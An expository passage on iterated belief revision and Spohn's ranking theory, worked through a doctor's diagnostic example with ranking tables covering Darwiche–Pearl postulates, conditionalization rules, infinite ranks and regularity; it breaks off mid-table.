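After one revision, the doctor believes that the patient has flu and a rash, but has no new ranking of the possibilities. To respond to the flu test, the doctor needs to know which possibility without flu is now the most plausible. The new beliefs rule out all of those possibilities equally, so they don't determine which is most plausible.

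Huber illustrates the problem with Sophia, who expects rain on Tuesday and sun on Wednesday and thinks weather forecasts are never wrong. On Monday she hears a forecast of rain for both days. She trusts forecasts more firmly than she expects sun on Wednesday, so she stops expecting sun that day. Then Tuesday turns out sunny. Either she misheard the forecast or forecasts are sometimes wrong, but AGM theory gives her no new order for choosing between these explanations. Her original order doesn't help, because when she held it she did not yet believe there was such a forecast.

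An early proposal by Gärdenfors had the agent keep using the old order. Spohn objects that the order is part of the agent's state of belief and may change too. The doctor's table shows the problem. After seeing the rash, the doctor learns that the patient does not have malaria. This is compatible with the doctor's beliefs that the patient has flu and a rash, so by Preservation the doctor should keep both. But the most plausible possibility without malaria in the original table is a cold with no rash, so a doctor who went back to that table would conclude that the patient has no rash, despite having seen it.

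Revision therefore has to produce a new order as well as new beliefs. Gärdenfors and Hans Rott call this the principle of categorical matching, the requirement that an agent's state after a revision be of the same kind as its state before.

### The Darwiche–Pearl postulates

Darwiche and Pearl's four postulates (1997) limit how the order may change. In the table below, E is the evidence, w and v are possibilities, w ≤ v means that w is at least as plausible as v, and w < v means that w is strictly more plausible. A prime marks the order after the agent has accepted E. *Iterated Belief Change, Computationally* (Sauerwald and Beierle, 2022) gives both the conditions on the order and the matching conditions on beliefs.

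| Where w and v lie | Condition on the order | Consequence for beliefs after further evidence B |
|---|---|---|
| Both in E | w ≤ v exactly when w ≤′ v | If B entails E, learning E first makes no difference. |
| Both outside E | w ≤ v exactly when w ≤′ v | If B contradicts E, learning E first makes no difference. |
| w in E, v outside | If w < v, then w <′ v | If the agent would believe E after learning B alone, it also believes E after learning E and then B. |
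| w in E, v outside | If w ≤ v, then w ≤′ v | If learning B alone would not make the agent disbelieve E, neither does learning E and then B. |

Under the first condition, news of a rash cannot change whether the doctor finds a cold with a rash more plausible than malaria with a rash, because the news does not distinguish the two. The second condition also preserves the order among the possibilities without a rash, so if the doctor looks again and finds clear skin, the doctor returns to believing in a cold. The last two conditions prevent evidence for a rash from making a possibility with a rash fall behind one without a rash.

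The four postulates leave open whether, after the flu test, the doctor should believe that there is a rash, believe that there is not, or suspend judgment. "Not flu" neither entails nor contradicts a rash, so the first two do not apply. A doctor who learned "not flu" without having seen the rash would believe that there was no rash, so the last two do not apply either.

The AGM and Darwiche–Pearl postulates still leave much freedom in how an agent revises. For every function that a Turing machine can compute, Sauerwald and Beierle construct a revision method that satisfies the postulates and computes that function through a series of revisions. Four possibilities are enough, because their ranks can encode the machine's state and the contents of its tape.

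### Natural and lexicographic revision

Two well-known methods satisfy the four conditions and use only the order. In Craig Boutilier's natural revision, the agent moves the most plausible possibilities in E to the front and leaves everything else in its old order. In Abhaya Nayak's lexicographic revision, the agent puts every possibility in E ahead of every possibility outside E and keeps the old order within each group.

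The numbers below give only places in the order, starting from 0, so the gaps between them have no meaning.

| | Start | Natural: rash | Natural: then not flu | Lexicographic: rash | Lexicographic: then not flu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold, no rash | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Flu, no rash | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Malaria, no rash | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Cold, rash | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Flu, rash | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
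| Malaria, rash | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 1 |

Under both methods, the doctor concludes from the rash that the patient has flu. After the flu test, a doctor using natural revision believes the patient has a cold and no rash, while one using lexicographic revision believes the patient has a cold and a rash.

Spohn considered both methods in 1988, before they had these names, and rejected them as opposite extremes. Under natural revision, the agent gives up the evidence as soon as one consequence of its new beliefs turns out to be false. The doctor inferred flu from the rash, so when a test rules out flu, the doctor stops believing in the rash as well, although the test had nothing to do with the patient's skin. Lexicographic revision makes even malaria with a rash more plausible than a cold without one, which Spohn thinks only the most certain evidence could justify.

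Spohn also objects that neither method lets an agent undo a change. If the doctor learns that there is no rash after all, lexicographic revision puts all three possibilities without a rash first. Malaria without a rash, originally last, is now ahead of flu with a rash. Under natural revision, flu with a rash ends up ahead of flu without one. The original order is lost because an order does not record how far apart the possibilities were.

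Spohn concludes that no single degree of firmness suits all evidence, so the agent has to specify how firmly it accepts each piece. Rott and others developed a comparative version, which Rott calls two-dimensional revision, in which the agent accepts the evidence at least as firmly as some other sentence. Sophia might trust her eyes at least as much as she trusts forecasts. This comparison narrows the possible new orders, but the agent still needs a method to choose among them, whereas a numerical firmness determines the new order.

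### Spohn conditionalization

Spohn's rule takes the evidence E and its firmness n, the rank that not-E will have afterwards. The agent first lowers all the possibilities in E by the same amount, until the most plausible of them has rank 0. It then shifts all the possibilities outside E together, up or down, until the most plausible of those has rank n. If E and not-E both have finite ranks, the new rank of any proposition B is

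κ′(B) = min{κ(B|E), κ(B|not-E) + n}.

The rule preserves all ranks conditional on E and all ranks conditional on not-E. Evidence about whether there is a rash shifts the rash column relative to the other column, but doesn't change the distances within either.

The doctor's ranks in the rash column fall from 3, 2 and 4 to 1, 0 and 2, whatever the firmness. The ranks in the other column start at 0, 1 and 6 and rise by 1 or 3, depending on the firmness. The next table compares these two cases. In both, the doctor then accepts "not flu" with firmness 3.

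| | Start | Rash at 1 | Then not flu | Rash at 3 | Then not flu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold, no rash | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Flu, no rash | 1 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 7 |
| Malaria, no rash | 6 | 7 | 6 | 9 | 8 |
| Cold, rash | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Flu, rash | 2 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Malaria, rash | 4 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

If the doctor accepts the rash with firmness 1, a cold with a rash and a cold without one are tied at rank 1. After the flu test, both have rank 0, so the doctor believes the patient has a cold but has no belief about whether there is a rash. With firmness 3, a cold without a rash is two ranks behind a cold with one, so after the test the doctor believes the patient has a cold and a rash. Any firmness of 2 or more for the rash gives these same beliefs. The firmness of "not flu" affects only how hard it would be to make the doctor believe in flu again.

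In the second case, the doctor still believes there is a rash, but the firmness of that belief falls from 3 to 2 because flu was part of what made a rash plausible. Sophia's problem has a similar solution. With Huber's numbers, she believes with firmness 13 that she heard the forecast correctly and with firmness 6 that forecasts are always right. When Tuesday is sunny, she gives up the less firm belief and again expects sun on Wednesday.

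The same formula covers more than revision. The doctor begins by believing "no rash" with firmness 2. Accepting it with firmness 2 changes nothing, a higher number strengthens the belief, 1 weakens it, and 0 removes it, which is called contraction. Changes are also reversible, so a doctor who has accepted the rash with firmness 3 can restore every number in the original table by accepting "no rash" with firmness 2.

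Huber notes that ranking theory satisfies the Darwiche–Pearl postulates. The formula does so as long as the agent ends up believing the evidence at least as firmly as before. If the doctor weakens "no rash" from 2 to 1, flu without a rash, which had been strictly more plausible than flu with a rash, becomes tied with it at rank 1, so the third condition fails. The postulates concern accepting evidence, and this change weakens the agent's belief in it, so the failure is not a defect in the rule.

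Evidence can also bear on several alternatives at once. A partition is a set of propositions E₁, E₂ and so on, exactly one of which is true. If the evidence gives each Eᵢ a new rank nᵢ, with the lowest set to 0, then

κ′(B) = min over i of {κ(B|Eᵢ) + nᵢ}.

For example, a blood test might leave flu at rank 0, a cold at 2 and malaria at 4. Adding the old conditional ranks of a rash puts flu with a rash at rank 1, a cold with a rash at 5 and malaria with a rash at 4. The rank of a rash falls from 2 to 1, although nobody has examined the patient's skin. This method is the counterpart of Richard Jeffrey's rule for probabilities, in which experience directly changes the probabilities of some propositions and the agent adjusts the rest.

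Spohn holds that rules of this kind describe how an agent should adjust its other beliefs to fit after experience has changed some of them. The theory does not cover how a glimpse of red skin should lead to firmness 1 or 3. The rule can therefore require two doctors who saw the same patient to believe different things, if the sight affected them differently.

### Shenoy conditionalization

Prakash Shenoy's version replaces the resulting rank with the impact of the evidence. The agent adds a number zᵢ to every possibility in Eᵢ, with the smallest zᵢ equal to 0, and then subtracts whatever is necessary to bring the lowest rank back to 0:

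κ′(B) = min over i of {κ(B and Eᵢ) + zᵢ} − m,

where m = min over i of {κ(Eᵢ) + zᵢ}.

If a report of a rash has an impact of 3, the doctor adds 3 to the rank of each possibility without a rash and then subtracts 2 from every rank. The result is the same as accepting the rash with firmness 1, because the first two ranks of impact only cancel the doctor's earlier disbelief. An impact of 5 gives firmness 3.

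Each rule can express any finite change that the other can. For evidence E with impact z, the resulting firmness is z + κ(not-E) − κ(E), and if this is negative, the agent still disbelieves E. Which rule to use depends on whether the number describes the resulting firmness or the strength of the evidence. Spohn's rule suits a doctor who examines the skin in good light and ends up with firmness 3, whatever the doctor thought beforehand. Shenoy's suits a report from a nurse of known reliability, since the report's strength does not depend on what the doctor already believed.

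The difference matters when evidence repeats. If the doctor accepts the rash with firmness 1 and then accepts it again with firmness 1, the second step changes nothing. If two independent reports each have an impact of 3, the doctor accepts the rash with firmness 1 after the first and 4 after the second. Anyone who treats a source's reliability as the resulting firmness will therefore miss the extra support from a second source.

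### When the order of evidence matters

Natural revision can produce different beliefs when the same evidence arrives in a different order. If the doctor learns "not flu" before seeing the rash, the ranking doesn't change, because the doctor already believes the patient has a cold. The rash then makes flu with a rash the most plausible possibility, so the doctor believes the patient has flu, even though the test excluded it and a cold with a rash would have fitted both pieces of evidence. With lexicographic revision, the doctor believes the patient has a cold with a rash in either order, but the ranking of the less plausible possibilities still depends on the order.

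The result of Spohn's rule also depends on the order in which evidence is accepted. Suppose the doctor accepts both the rash and "not flu" with firmness 3. In either order, the doctor comes to believe that the patient has a cold with a rash, but the ranks differ. If the doctor accepts the rash first, the final firmness is 2 for the rash and 3 for "not flu". If the doctor accepts it second, the final firmness is 3 for the rash and 1 for "not flu". If a later test rules out a cold, the doctor will believe the patient has malaria if the rash came first, but will be undecided between malaria and flu if it came second.

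This happens because flu and a rash support each other. Learning that the patient doesn't have flu makes a rash less plausible, and learning of the rash makes flu more plausible. Each new piece of evidence is accepted with its full stated firmness, which lowers the firmness of the earlier piece. In Shenoy's terms, the flu test has an impact of 4 if it comes after the rash and 2 if it comes before, so the same firmness corresponds to tests of different strength.

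If each piece of evidence has the same finite impact regardless of order, the final ranks are the same in any order, because the agent only adds fixed numbers to the rank of each possibility. Under Spohn's rule, order makes no difference in some cases. Spohn proves this for propositions A and B when the agent initially disbelieves none of "A and B", "A and not-B" and "not-A and B". Order also makes no difference when A and B are independent, meaning that the ranks of B and not-B are the same given A as given not-A, because changing the firmness of one then doesn't change the firmness of the other.

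Spohn thinks that order should sometimes matter, because two reports may conflict and the agent may have reason to give the later one priority. If the doctor accepts "rash" with firmness 3 and then "no rash" with firmness 3, the doctor ends up believing "no rash" with firmness 3. But two opposite reports of equal impact cancel out and return the doctor to the original table.

Order can matter even when an agent only gives up beliefs. A theorem in *Measuring Ranks via the Complete Laws of Iterated Contraction* (Spohn, 2007) gives the exact conditions under which the order of two contractions changes the resulting beliefs. The agent must believe both propositions, and each must be a reason for the other. At least one of them must also not be disbelieved on the supposition that the other is false.

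The doctor's beliefs that the patient has a cold and that there is no rash meet these conditions. If the doctor first gives up the belief that there is no rash, flu with a rash becomes an open possibility. The doctor then no longer believes the patient has a cold, so the second contraction changes nothing, and the doctor still believes that if there is no rash, the patient has a cold. If the doctor first gives up the belief that the patient has a cold, flu without a rash becomes an open possibility, and the doctor loses that conditional belief for good.

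### Where the numbers come from

The doctor's choices after the flu test depended on a difference of one or two ranks, so the numbers need a meaning. Asking people which of two things they find less plausible is much easier than asking them whether malaria is implausible to degree 4 or degree 6. Spohn compares this problem to that of measuring utility, a number for how much someone values an outcome. Economists became more willing to use such numbers after John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed how to derive them from a person's preferences.

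Hild and Spohn (2008), in *The Measurement of Ranks and the Laws of Iterated Contraction*, prove that the beliefs an agent keeps after repeated contractions determine its ranks up to multiplication by a constant. Contraction is better than revision for measuring ranks because the agent does not have to choose a firmness, since giving up a belief always means lowering its negation to rank 0.

A single contraction reveals an order. If the doctor gives up "no flu with a rash, and no malaria", the doctor stops disbelieving flu with a rash but continues to disbelieve malaria, so malaria has the higher rank. To compare distances, one needs a series of contractions. Take the gap between a cold with a rash and flu with a rash, which is 3 − 2, and the gap between malaria without a rash and malaria with one, which is 6 − 4. An observer who doesn't know these numbers can compare the gaps by asking the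 doctor to give up four disbeliefs in turn:

1. The doctor stops disbelieving "a cold or flu, with a rash". A cold with a rash falls from 3 to 1 and flu with a rash from 2 to 0.
2. The doctor stops disbelieving malaria. Without a rash it falls from 6 to 2, and with a rash from 4 to 0.
3. The doctor stops disbelieving "a cold with a rash, or malaria without one". These now have ranks 1 and 2, so they fall to 0 and 1.
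4. The doctor would stop disbelieving "flu with a rash, or malaria with one", but both already have rank 0.

The doctor no longer disbelieves a cold with a rash but still disbelieves malaria without a rash. The observer can conclude from the doctor's beliefs alone that the first gap is smaller. If the gaps had been equal, both possibilities would have reached rank 0. By comparing enough gaps, the observer can recover the whole scale except for its unit.

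The theorem requires enough propositions to compare, so Spohn assumes that every proposition of finite rank has several mutually exclusive counterparts of the same rank, and that the algebra contains propositions to match any gap. Small models do not satisfy these conditions. With only three possibilities, ranks of 0, 1 and 5 lead to exactly the same contractions as ranks of 0, 1 and 6. The theorem also assumes that the agent's contractions obey certain laws, one of which is equivalent to the Darwiche–Pearl postulates. Under another, an agent who gives up two disbeliefs that logically exclude each other must get the same result in either order. The method therefore measures the ranks of an ideal agent, and carrying it out would take unusual patience.

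Huber (2007) takes a more direct measure from Spohn in *The Consistency Argument for Ranking Functions*. The rank of a proposition is the number of independent, minimally reliable sources that would have to assert it before the agent stopped disbelieving it. In Huber's example, someone disbelieves that Sacramento is the capital of California. If that person stops disbelieving it after exactly n passers-by have said it is, the proposition's rank was n. Two such sources would make the doctor stop disbelieving that there is a rash, and a third would make the doctor believe it. Each source has an impact of 1 in Shenoy's sense.

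Real sources are rarely independent or equally reliable. One expert may outweigh a dozen preachers. A parent who has heard one child confess to drinking the last of the red wine learns little when another child says it is gone. Huber accepts this and treats the minimally reliable source as a theoretical unit, so every real source's reliability is a multiple of it. The definition then concerns what the agent would do with an unlimited supply of minimally reliable sources. This gives the ranks a meaning, but anyone measuring an actual doctor's ranks must still judge how many units a nurse's report is worth.

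### The consistency argument

Huber argues that an agent's degrees of disbelief should obey the ranking axioms and that the agent should update them by these rules. The argument follows the pattern of the Dutch book argument for probability, in which someone whose betting odds violate the probability axioms can end up accepting a set of bets that guarantees a loss. Huber replaces the bets with counts of sources and the guaranteed loss with beliefs that are inconsistent or not closed under logical consequence.

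Suppose the doctor would stop disbelieving "flu with a rash" after reports from two sources, but would need three to stop disbelieving "a rash", which violates the ranking axioms. Two sources now report flu with a rash. Huber assumes that a source that asserts a proposition also asserts its consequences with the same reliability, so both have reported a rash too. The doctor no longer disbelieves flu with a rash but still believes that there is no rash. These beliefs are not closed, because "no rash" entails "no flu with a rash", which the doctor no longer believes. The third ranking axiom prevents this by giving "a rash" a rank no higher than that of any way of having one.

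Huber's theorem extends this to conditional beliefs and future evidence. An ideal agent's beliefs are consistent and closed, and would remain so after any finite series of experiences, if and only if its counts form a ranking function and it updates them by the ranking rules. Huber treats this as advice about means and ends, because an agent who wants only true beliefs, and as many of them as possible, needs beliefs that stay consistent and closed. The advice does not apply to an agent without that aim.

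Consistency and closure cannot select the update rules without further assumptions, because natural and lexicographic revision also leave the doctor with consistent and closed beliefs, whatever the evidence. Huber acknowledges that the theorem rests on assumptions that the handbook chapter does not spell out. Much of the result depends on a condition in the update rules themselves, that experience directly affects only the ranks of the propositions in the partition. If the ranks conditional on those propositions therefore stay the same, Spohn's formula follows by arithmetic. Someone who prefers lexicographic revision would reject the inference that the conditional ranks stay the same, and the appeal to consistency would not persuade them.

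### Evidence that undermines earlier evidence

Because conditional ranks stay fixed, two independent propositions remain independent after the agent changes the firmness of either one. Yi Jin and Michael Thielscher had wanted revision to preserve independence, but Huber argues that their definition counts too many propositions as independent. On their definition, a belief is independent of another if the agent would keep it after learning that the other is false. The doctor disbelieves malaria with or without a rash, so "not malaria" would count as independent of "no rash". Yet a rash is a reason for malaria, and the ranks reflect this because malaria has rank 2 given a rash and rank 6 given no rash.

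Jonathan Weisberg argues that preserving independence causes a problem when an agent learns that an earlier observation was unreliable. *For True Conditionalizers Weisberg's Paradox is a False Alarm* (Huber 2014) presents the case as follows. Sophia looks at a sock, and her probability that it is red rises from 0.1 to 0.9. She then learns that the lighting makes every sock look red, so her probability should return to 0.1. But before she looked, the lighting was independent of the sock's actual colour. If the experience directly changes only her probability that the sock is red, the lighting and the colour remain independent, and learning about the lighting leaves her probability at 0.9.

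Weisberg extends the objection to ranking theory. Suppose the doctor's lamp might make healthy skin look red. Before the examination, the doctor disbelieves to degree 2 that the patient has a rash and to degree 4 that the lamp is misleading, and treats the two as independent. The doctor then looks at the patient and comes to believe with firmness 2 that there is a rash. The table compares two ways of representing this.

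| | Before looking | Evidence about the rash alone | Evidence about the rash and the lamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rash, normal lamp | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Rash, misleading lamp | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| No rash, normal lamp | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| No rash, misleading lamp | 4 | 6 | 2 |

In the middle column, the doctor has applied Spohn's rule to "rash" and "no rash". If the doctor now learns that the lamp is misleading, only the second and fourth rows remain, and "rash" is still two ranks more plausible than "no rash". The discovery should undermine the doctor's belief in the rash, but it has no effect on it.

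Huber replies that the middle column describes an unusual doctor. If the experience changes only the rank of a rash, the doctor has learned nothing about what caused the change. For all the doctor believes, the cause might have been a colleague's remark, clairvoyance or a lapse of reason, so the doctor has no reason to think the lamp is relevant. A doctor who knows that the belief came from looking at the skin has learned more, and the input to the rule should include that extra information.

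The last column shows how. Red-looking skin counts against the combination of no rash and a normal lamp, because the skin would then have looked healthy. The doctor gives that combination an impact of 5, then subtracts 2 from every rank. The doctor believes in a rash with firmness 2, as before, but the rank of a misleading lamp has fallen from 4 to 2. If the doctor then learns that the lamp is misleading, "no rash" is two ranks more plausible than a rash, as it was before the doctor looked.

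Huber concludes that Weisberg's case affects when an agent can apply the rule to a given partition, but not whether the rule is valid. This reply answers the charge of inconsistency, but it requires the agent to include everything that the experience bears on, and neither Spohn's rule nor Shenoy's determines what those things are. Makeup, sunburn or the doctor's own eyesight might also explain why the skin looked red. A doctor who has never considered the lamp cannot include it in the partition, and so cannot prepare in this way for discovering that it was misleading.

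## Evidence the agent had ruled out

Every revision so far has dealt with evidence of finite rank. The less cautious doctor is sure that the patient has never been near a malarial region and gives both malaria possibilities rank ∞, but leaves the other ranks unchanged. The blood test then comes back positive for malaria.

### Why an infinite rank is permanent

To accept that the patient has malaria, the doctor needs to know how plausible a rash is given malaria. This conditional rank should be the number x for which κ(M) + x = κ(M and r). When κ(M) and κ(M and r) are both ∞, every x satisfies this equation, because ∞ + 0, ∞ + 5 and ∞ + ∞ all equal ∞. In the original table, malaria had rank 4 with a rash and 6 without one, so the doctor expected a malaria patient to have a rash, but raising both ranks to ∞ erased that expectation.

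Spohn's rule does not avoid this problem. As Huber states it, a special clause requires any member of the partition with rank ∞ to keep that rank, whatever the agent experiences. Indirect evidence cannot lower the rank either. If the doctor sees a rash, malaria with a rash moves from ∞ to ∞ − 2, which is still ∞. Under Shenoy's rule, a positive test with an impact of 5 adds 5 to each cold and flu possibility, and the doctor then subtracts 5 from everything, which restores the original table. A thousand positive tests would also leave it unchanged. If the doctor's algebra distinguished a positive test from malaria itself, the doctor could accept each result but would have to conclude every time that it was a false positive.

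An agent can come to rule out later evidence by treating earlier evidence as certain. In what Huber calls plain conditionalization, the agent gives the negation of the evidence rank ∞ and keeps only the ranks conditional on the evidence. Applying the rules again later cannot reverse this. A doctor who instead accepted "not malaria" with firmness 100 would give malaria with a rash rank 100 and malaria without a rash rank 102. If the doctor later accepted malaria, they would again expect a rash, with the same margin of 2 as before.

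Spohn, in *Isaac Levi's Potentially Surprising Epistemological Picture*, accepts that rank ∞ is permanent and reserves it for the negations of a priori beliefs that no experience could overturn. A belief about where a patient has travelled is not one of these. Levi holds that an inquirer has no doubt about their full beliefs, and that anything those beliefs exclude is maximally surprising, but that the inquirer can still find reasons to give them up. The inquirer does so by a separate procedure, contraction, which aims to lose as little valuable information as possible. Under Levi's approach, the doctor could therefore reopen the question of malaria, but how they did so would depend on informational value, not degrees of surprise, and Spohn doubts that anyone knows how to measure informational value.

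### Supposing what one has ruled out

One could stipulate the conditional ranks when the condition has rank ∞. Goldszmidt and Pearl (1996), in *Qualitative probabilities for default reasoning, belief revision, and causal modeling*, set them all to ∞. Every possibility in their system has a finite rank, so only contradictions have rank ∞ and the stipulation never applies to a condition like malaria. If the doctor applied it to malaria, every proposition would have rank ∞ given malaria, and the doctor would then believe every proposition and its negation.

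In *Ranking Functions and Rankings on Languages*, Huber sets the conditional rank to 0 for every proposition except the contradiction. This ensures that conditional ranks always obey the ranking axioms. But all six possibilities, including the four without malaria, then have rank 0 given malaria. So when the doctor supposes that the patient has malaria, the doctor believes only logical truths, and therefore does not believe that the patient has malaria.

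In 1988, Spohn considered another option for the simpler schemes that assign a set of open possibilities to each piece of evidence. The agent believes only the evidence and its consequences, so the doctor would at least believe that the patient has malaria. Spohn found this "a bit more pleasant" than believing everything, since induction merely stops, whereas it "goes crazy" if the agent believes everything.

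None of these conventions lets the doctor work out whether to expect a rash. Rank ∞ also remains permanent under all of them, because Huber's update rules still apply only to evidence of finite rank.

### Keeping every rank finite

The simplest precaution is to use a regular ranking, which assigns ∞ only to contradictions. A regular ranking exists for any algebra, however large. For example, giving every consistent proposition rank 0 satisfies all three axioms, although an agent with this ranking would have no opinions.

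More opinionated agents can be regular too. Suppose someone throws an infinitely thin dart at a line. Huber describes a ranking for this case on an algebra containing only the countable sets of points (those whose members can be listed, even if the list never ends) and their complements. Every non-empty countable set has rank 1, and every uncountable set has rank 0. For each point, the agent disbelieves that the dart will hit it but could accept the news that it did. This works because ranks do not have to add up to a fixed total, so any number of points can share rank 1. However, we cannot build this ranking from the ranks of single points, the way we built the doctor's. The whole line would then get the rank of its least disbelieved point, which is 1, but the axioms require it to have rank 0.

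Infinite models also show that regularity can still leave some possibilities with rank ∞. In an adaptation of another of Huber's examples, a doctor with an endless queue of patients disbelieves to degree 2 that the first has malaria, to degree 3 that the second does, and so on. The doctor's disbelief that several named patients all have malaria is as firm as the firmest of these individual disbeliefs. Every consistent sentence about finitely many patients then has a finite rank. But a possibility in which infinitely many patients have malaria must rank above every finite number, so its rank is ∞. No single sentence of the doctor's language picks out that possibility, but an algebra that allowed infinitely long combinations of sentences would contain it.

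Keeping ranks finite also means that enough weak evidence can overcome any disbelief. A doctor who gives malaria rank 1,000 would come to believe that diagnosis after 1,001 independent reports from minimally reliable sources. That may be reasonable for malaria, but it seems wrong for claims so far-fetched that no number of such reports should establish them.

### Ranks beyond the finite numbers

Spohn's original theory can represent such stubbornness because its ranks are ordinal numbers. The first ordinal after all the natural numbers is ω, followed by ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on. Unlike ∞, these numbers preserve differences between ranks. Spohn defines β minus α as the unique ordinal that gives β when added on the right of α. If malaria has rank ω with a rash and ω + 2 without one, the difference is 2, so the doctor still expects a malaria patient to have a rash.

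In *Ordinal Conditional Functions for Nearly Counterfactual Revision*, Hunter (2016) uses such ranks for claims that are almost certainly false. For example, a dog owner disbelieves to degree 10 that the dog is overweight and to degree ω that it can fly. After five reports of strength 2 that the dog is overweight, the owner no longer disbelieves it, and a sixth would produce belief. No finite number of reports of that strength would persuade the owner that the dog can fly, but a single observation of infinite strength could.

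Much as Shenoy does, Hunter adds the strength of the evidence to the rank of each possibility that conflicts with it. The table applies this rule to the doctor, who receives one report of malaria with strength ω·2.

| | Before the report | After the report |
|---|---|---|
| Cold, no rash | 0 | ω |
| Flu, no rash | 1 | ω |
| Malaria, no rash | ω + 2 | 2 |
| Cold, rash | 3 | ω |
| Flu, rash | 2 | ω |
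| Malaria, rash | ω | 0 |

The doctor now believes that the patient has malaria and a rash. A report of strength ω would only have made malaria with a rash as plausible as the cold and flu possibilities, and reports of finite strength would have changed nothing.

The report has also erased the difference in plausibility between a cold and flu. Ordinal addition depends on order. Putting one item in front of an endless list leaves the same kind of list, so 1 + ω = ω, whereas ω + 1 is larger. Hunter's agent adds the new strength on the right, where an infinite strength erases any finite rank the possibility had before. If an equally strong report later ruled malaria out, the doctor would have no idea which of the other four possibilities to believe. Spohn's rule avoids this loss by adding the firmness on the left, but it takes the resulting firmness as given, so it does not explain why one strong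 report should succeed where a thousand weak ones fail.

Infinite ranks also let an agent learn about a situation it does not expect to meet. Suppose someone tells the dog owner that if the dog can fly, it has hollow bones. In Hunter's method, the owner changes the order only at the infinite levels where flying is possible, and keeps the same beliefs about ordinary dogs. A weak report that the dog flies will not make the owner believe that it has hollow bones, even though the owner has accepted the conditional. The Ramsey test would require that belief, so Hunter proposes restricting the test to reports strong enough to make the agent accept the "if" part.

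### Refusing the evidence

An agent could refuse such evidence instead of preparing for it, as credibility-limited revision allows. Booth, Fermé and colleagues give insufficient plausibility as one reason for refusing a sentence. Hansson and colleagues showed that the idea fits the standard framework of belief revision, with versions based on entrenchment and on spheres.

If the doctor counts a proposition as credible only when its rank is finite, a positive malaria test does not change the doctor's beliefs. They stay consistent, and the doctor avoids having to subtract ∞ from ∞. But the doctor still cannot discover that the patient has malaria, so refusing the evidence does not help an agent whose certainty was a mistake. Refusal makes more sense when the agent refuses claims above some high but finite rank. The agent can then make a refused claim slightly more plausible each time someone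 reports it, until it becomes credible. This does not work for a claim with rank ∞, because subtracting a finite amount from ∞ still leaves ∞.

Under most of these methods, the agent accepts or rejects a report as a whole. *Selective Credibility-Limited Belief Update* (2026) lets the agent accept only part of a report in belief update, which deals with changes in the world. Revision deals with new information about an unchanged world. Applied there, the same idea would let a doctor told that the patient has "malaria and a rash" accept the rash and reject the malaria.

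### Evidence with probability zero

Probability theory has a similar problem. Conditioning means dividing by the probability of the evidence, so a doctor who gives malaria probability zero would have to divide zero by zero to condition on malaria after a positive test. Conditioning on any evidence with positive probability leaves malaria at zero.

A regular probability function, which gives zero only to impossible propositions, would solve this for the doctor's six possibilities. In larger models there may be no such function. Pruss (2012), in *Cardinality and Bayesian regularity*, gives the examples of a thin dart hitting a particular point and a coin landing heads on all of infinitely many tosses. If the coin is fair, the probability of endless heads is at most ½, at most ¼, at most ⅛, and so on, so the only real value it can have is zero.

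Timothy Williamson argues against giving endless heads an infinitesimal probability p instead. Endless heads from the second toss onward is exactly the same kind of event, so it should also have probability p. But endless heads from the first toss requires one more head, which halves the probability. So p = p/2, and p must be zero. *More Trouble for Regular Probabilities* adds that regular probabilities can change when one moves or rotates a set of outcomes, even a simple one.

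Philosophers disagree about how much this matters. Hájek (*What Conditional Probability Could Not Be*) proves that every probability assignment has uncountably many trouble spots, where a genuine possibility has probability zero, an infinitesimal or vague probability, or no assigned probability. Pruss (2021, *A Classical Way Forward for the Regularity and Normalization Problems*) replies that infinite sequences of coin tosses do not come up in scientific practice, and that ordinary probabilities can be regular enough for the cases that do.

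Another response is to take conditional probability as basic instead of defining it by division. Karl Popper and Alfréd Rényi developed measures of this kind, which can give a probability conditional on a proposition whose own probability is zero. For a finite set of possibilities, Spohn describes such a measure as a sequence of ordinary probability functions, each of which gives probability 1 to some proposition that all the earlier ones gave zero. To condition on evidence, the agent uses the first function in the sequence that gives the evidence a positive probability.

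Suppose the doctor's first probability function divides all the probability between a cold and flu, and a second function, held in reserve for malaria, gives a rash probability 0.9. When the malaria test comes back positive, the doctor switches to the second function and expects a rash. This works only once because, as Huber explains, conditioning leaves the agent with a single ordinary probability function and no reserves. If the laboratory then reports that it mixed up the samples and the patient does not have malaria, the doctor again faces evidence of probability zero. AGM theory has the same defect. According to Huber, measures with reserve functions also have no straightforward counterpart of Jeffrey's rule, which the doctor would need to accept the test result without becoming certain of it.

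Ranked probabilities repair this by giving each function in the sequence a rank. A proposition's value is then the rank of the first function that gives it positive probability, paired with that probability. The doctor might put the cold-and-flu function at rank 0 and the malaria function at rank 4, so that malaria with a rash has the value ⟨4, 0.9⟩. The doctor then accepts malaria with firmness 3 by moving the malaria function to rank 0 and the cold-and-flu function to rank 3. Because the doctor still has both functions, the doctor can return to the cold-and-flu function when the laboratory admits its mistake.

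Spohn proposed this combination of ranks and probabilities but hesitates to adopt it as an account of belief. Any proposition with a positive rank has probability zero according to the function at rank 0, so even the weakest belief has probability 1. Spohn objects that people ordinarily believe things without being ready to bet everything on them, and therefore prefers to develop ranks and probabilities as separate theories.

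### The limit of regularity

A regular ranking keeps the doctor from being too certain about propositions in the algebra, but it can't allow for a possibility that the algebra leaves out. The doctor's original table is regular, but "the patient has neither a cold, nor flu, nor malaria" is true at none of its six possibilities, so in this model it is the contradiction and has rank ∞. The doctor is therefore maximally certain that the illness is one of the three, despite having taken care not to rule out malaria. If the patient has dengue, the doctor is wrong, and no choice of finite ranks for the six possibilities could have prevented the error.

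## Recognising evidence that the model cannot express

If a doctor's model leaves out dengue, the plausibility ranking itself may not reveal the omission, even when the evidence counts against every diagnosis in the model.

### Three tests that cancel out

Suppose the patient has dengue. The doctor orders three tests, one for each diagnosis in the table, and all three come back negative. Each result has an impact of 3 in Shenoy's sense, so the doctor adds 3 to the rank of every possibility with the disease tested for, then lowers all the ranks equally so that the lowest is 0 again.

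| | Start | After "not a cold" | After "not flu" | After "not malaria" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold, no rash | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Flu, no rash | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Malaria, no rash | 6 | 5 | 3 | 6 |
| Cold, rash | 3 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Flu, rash | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
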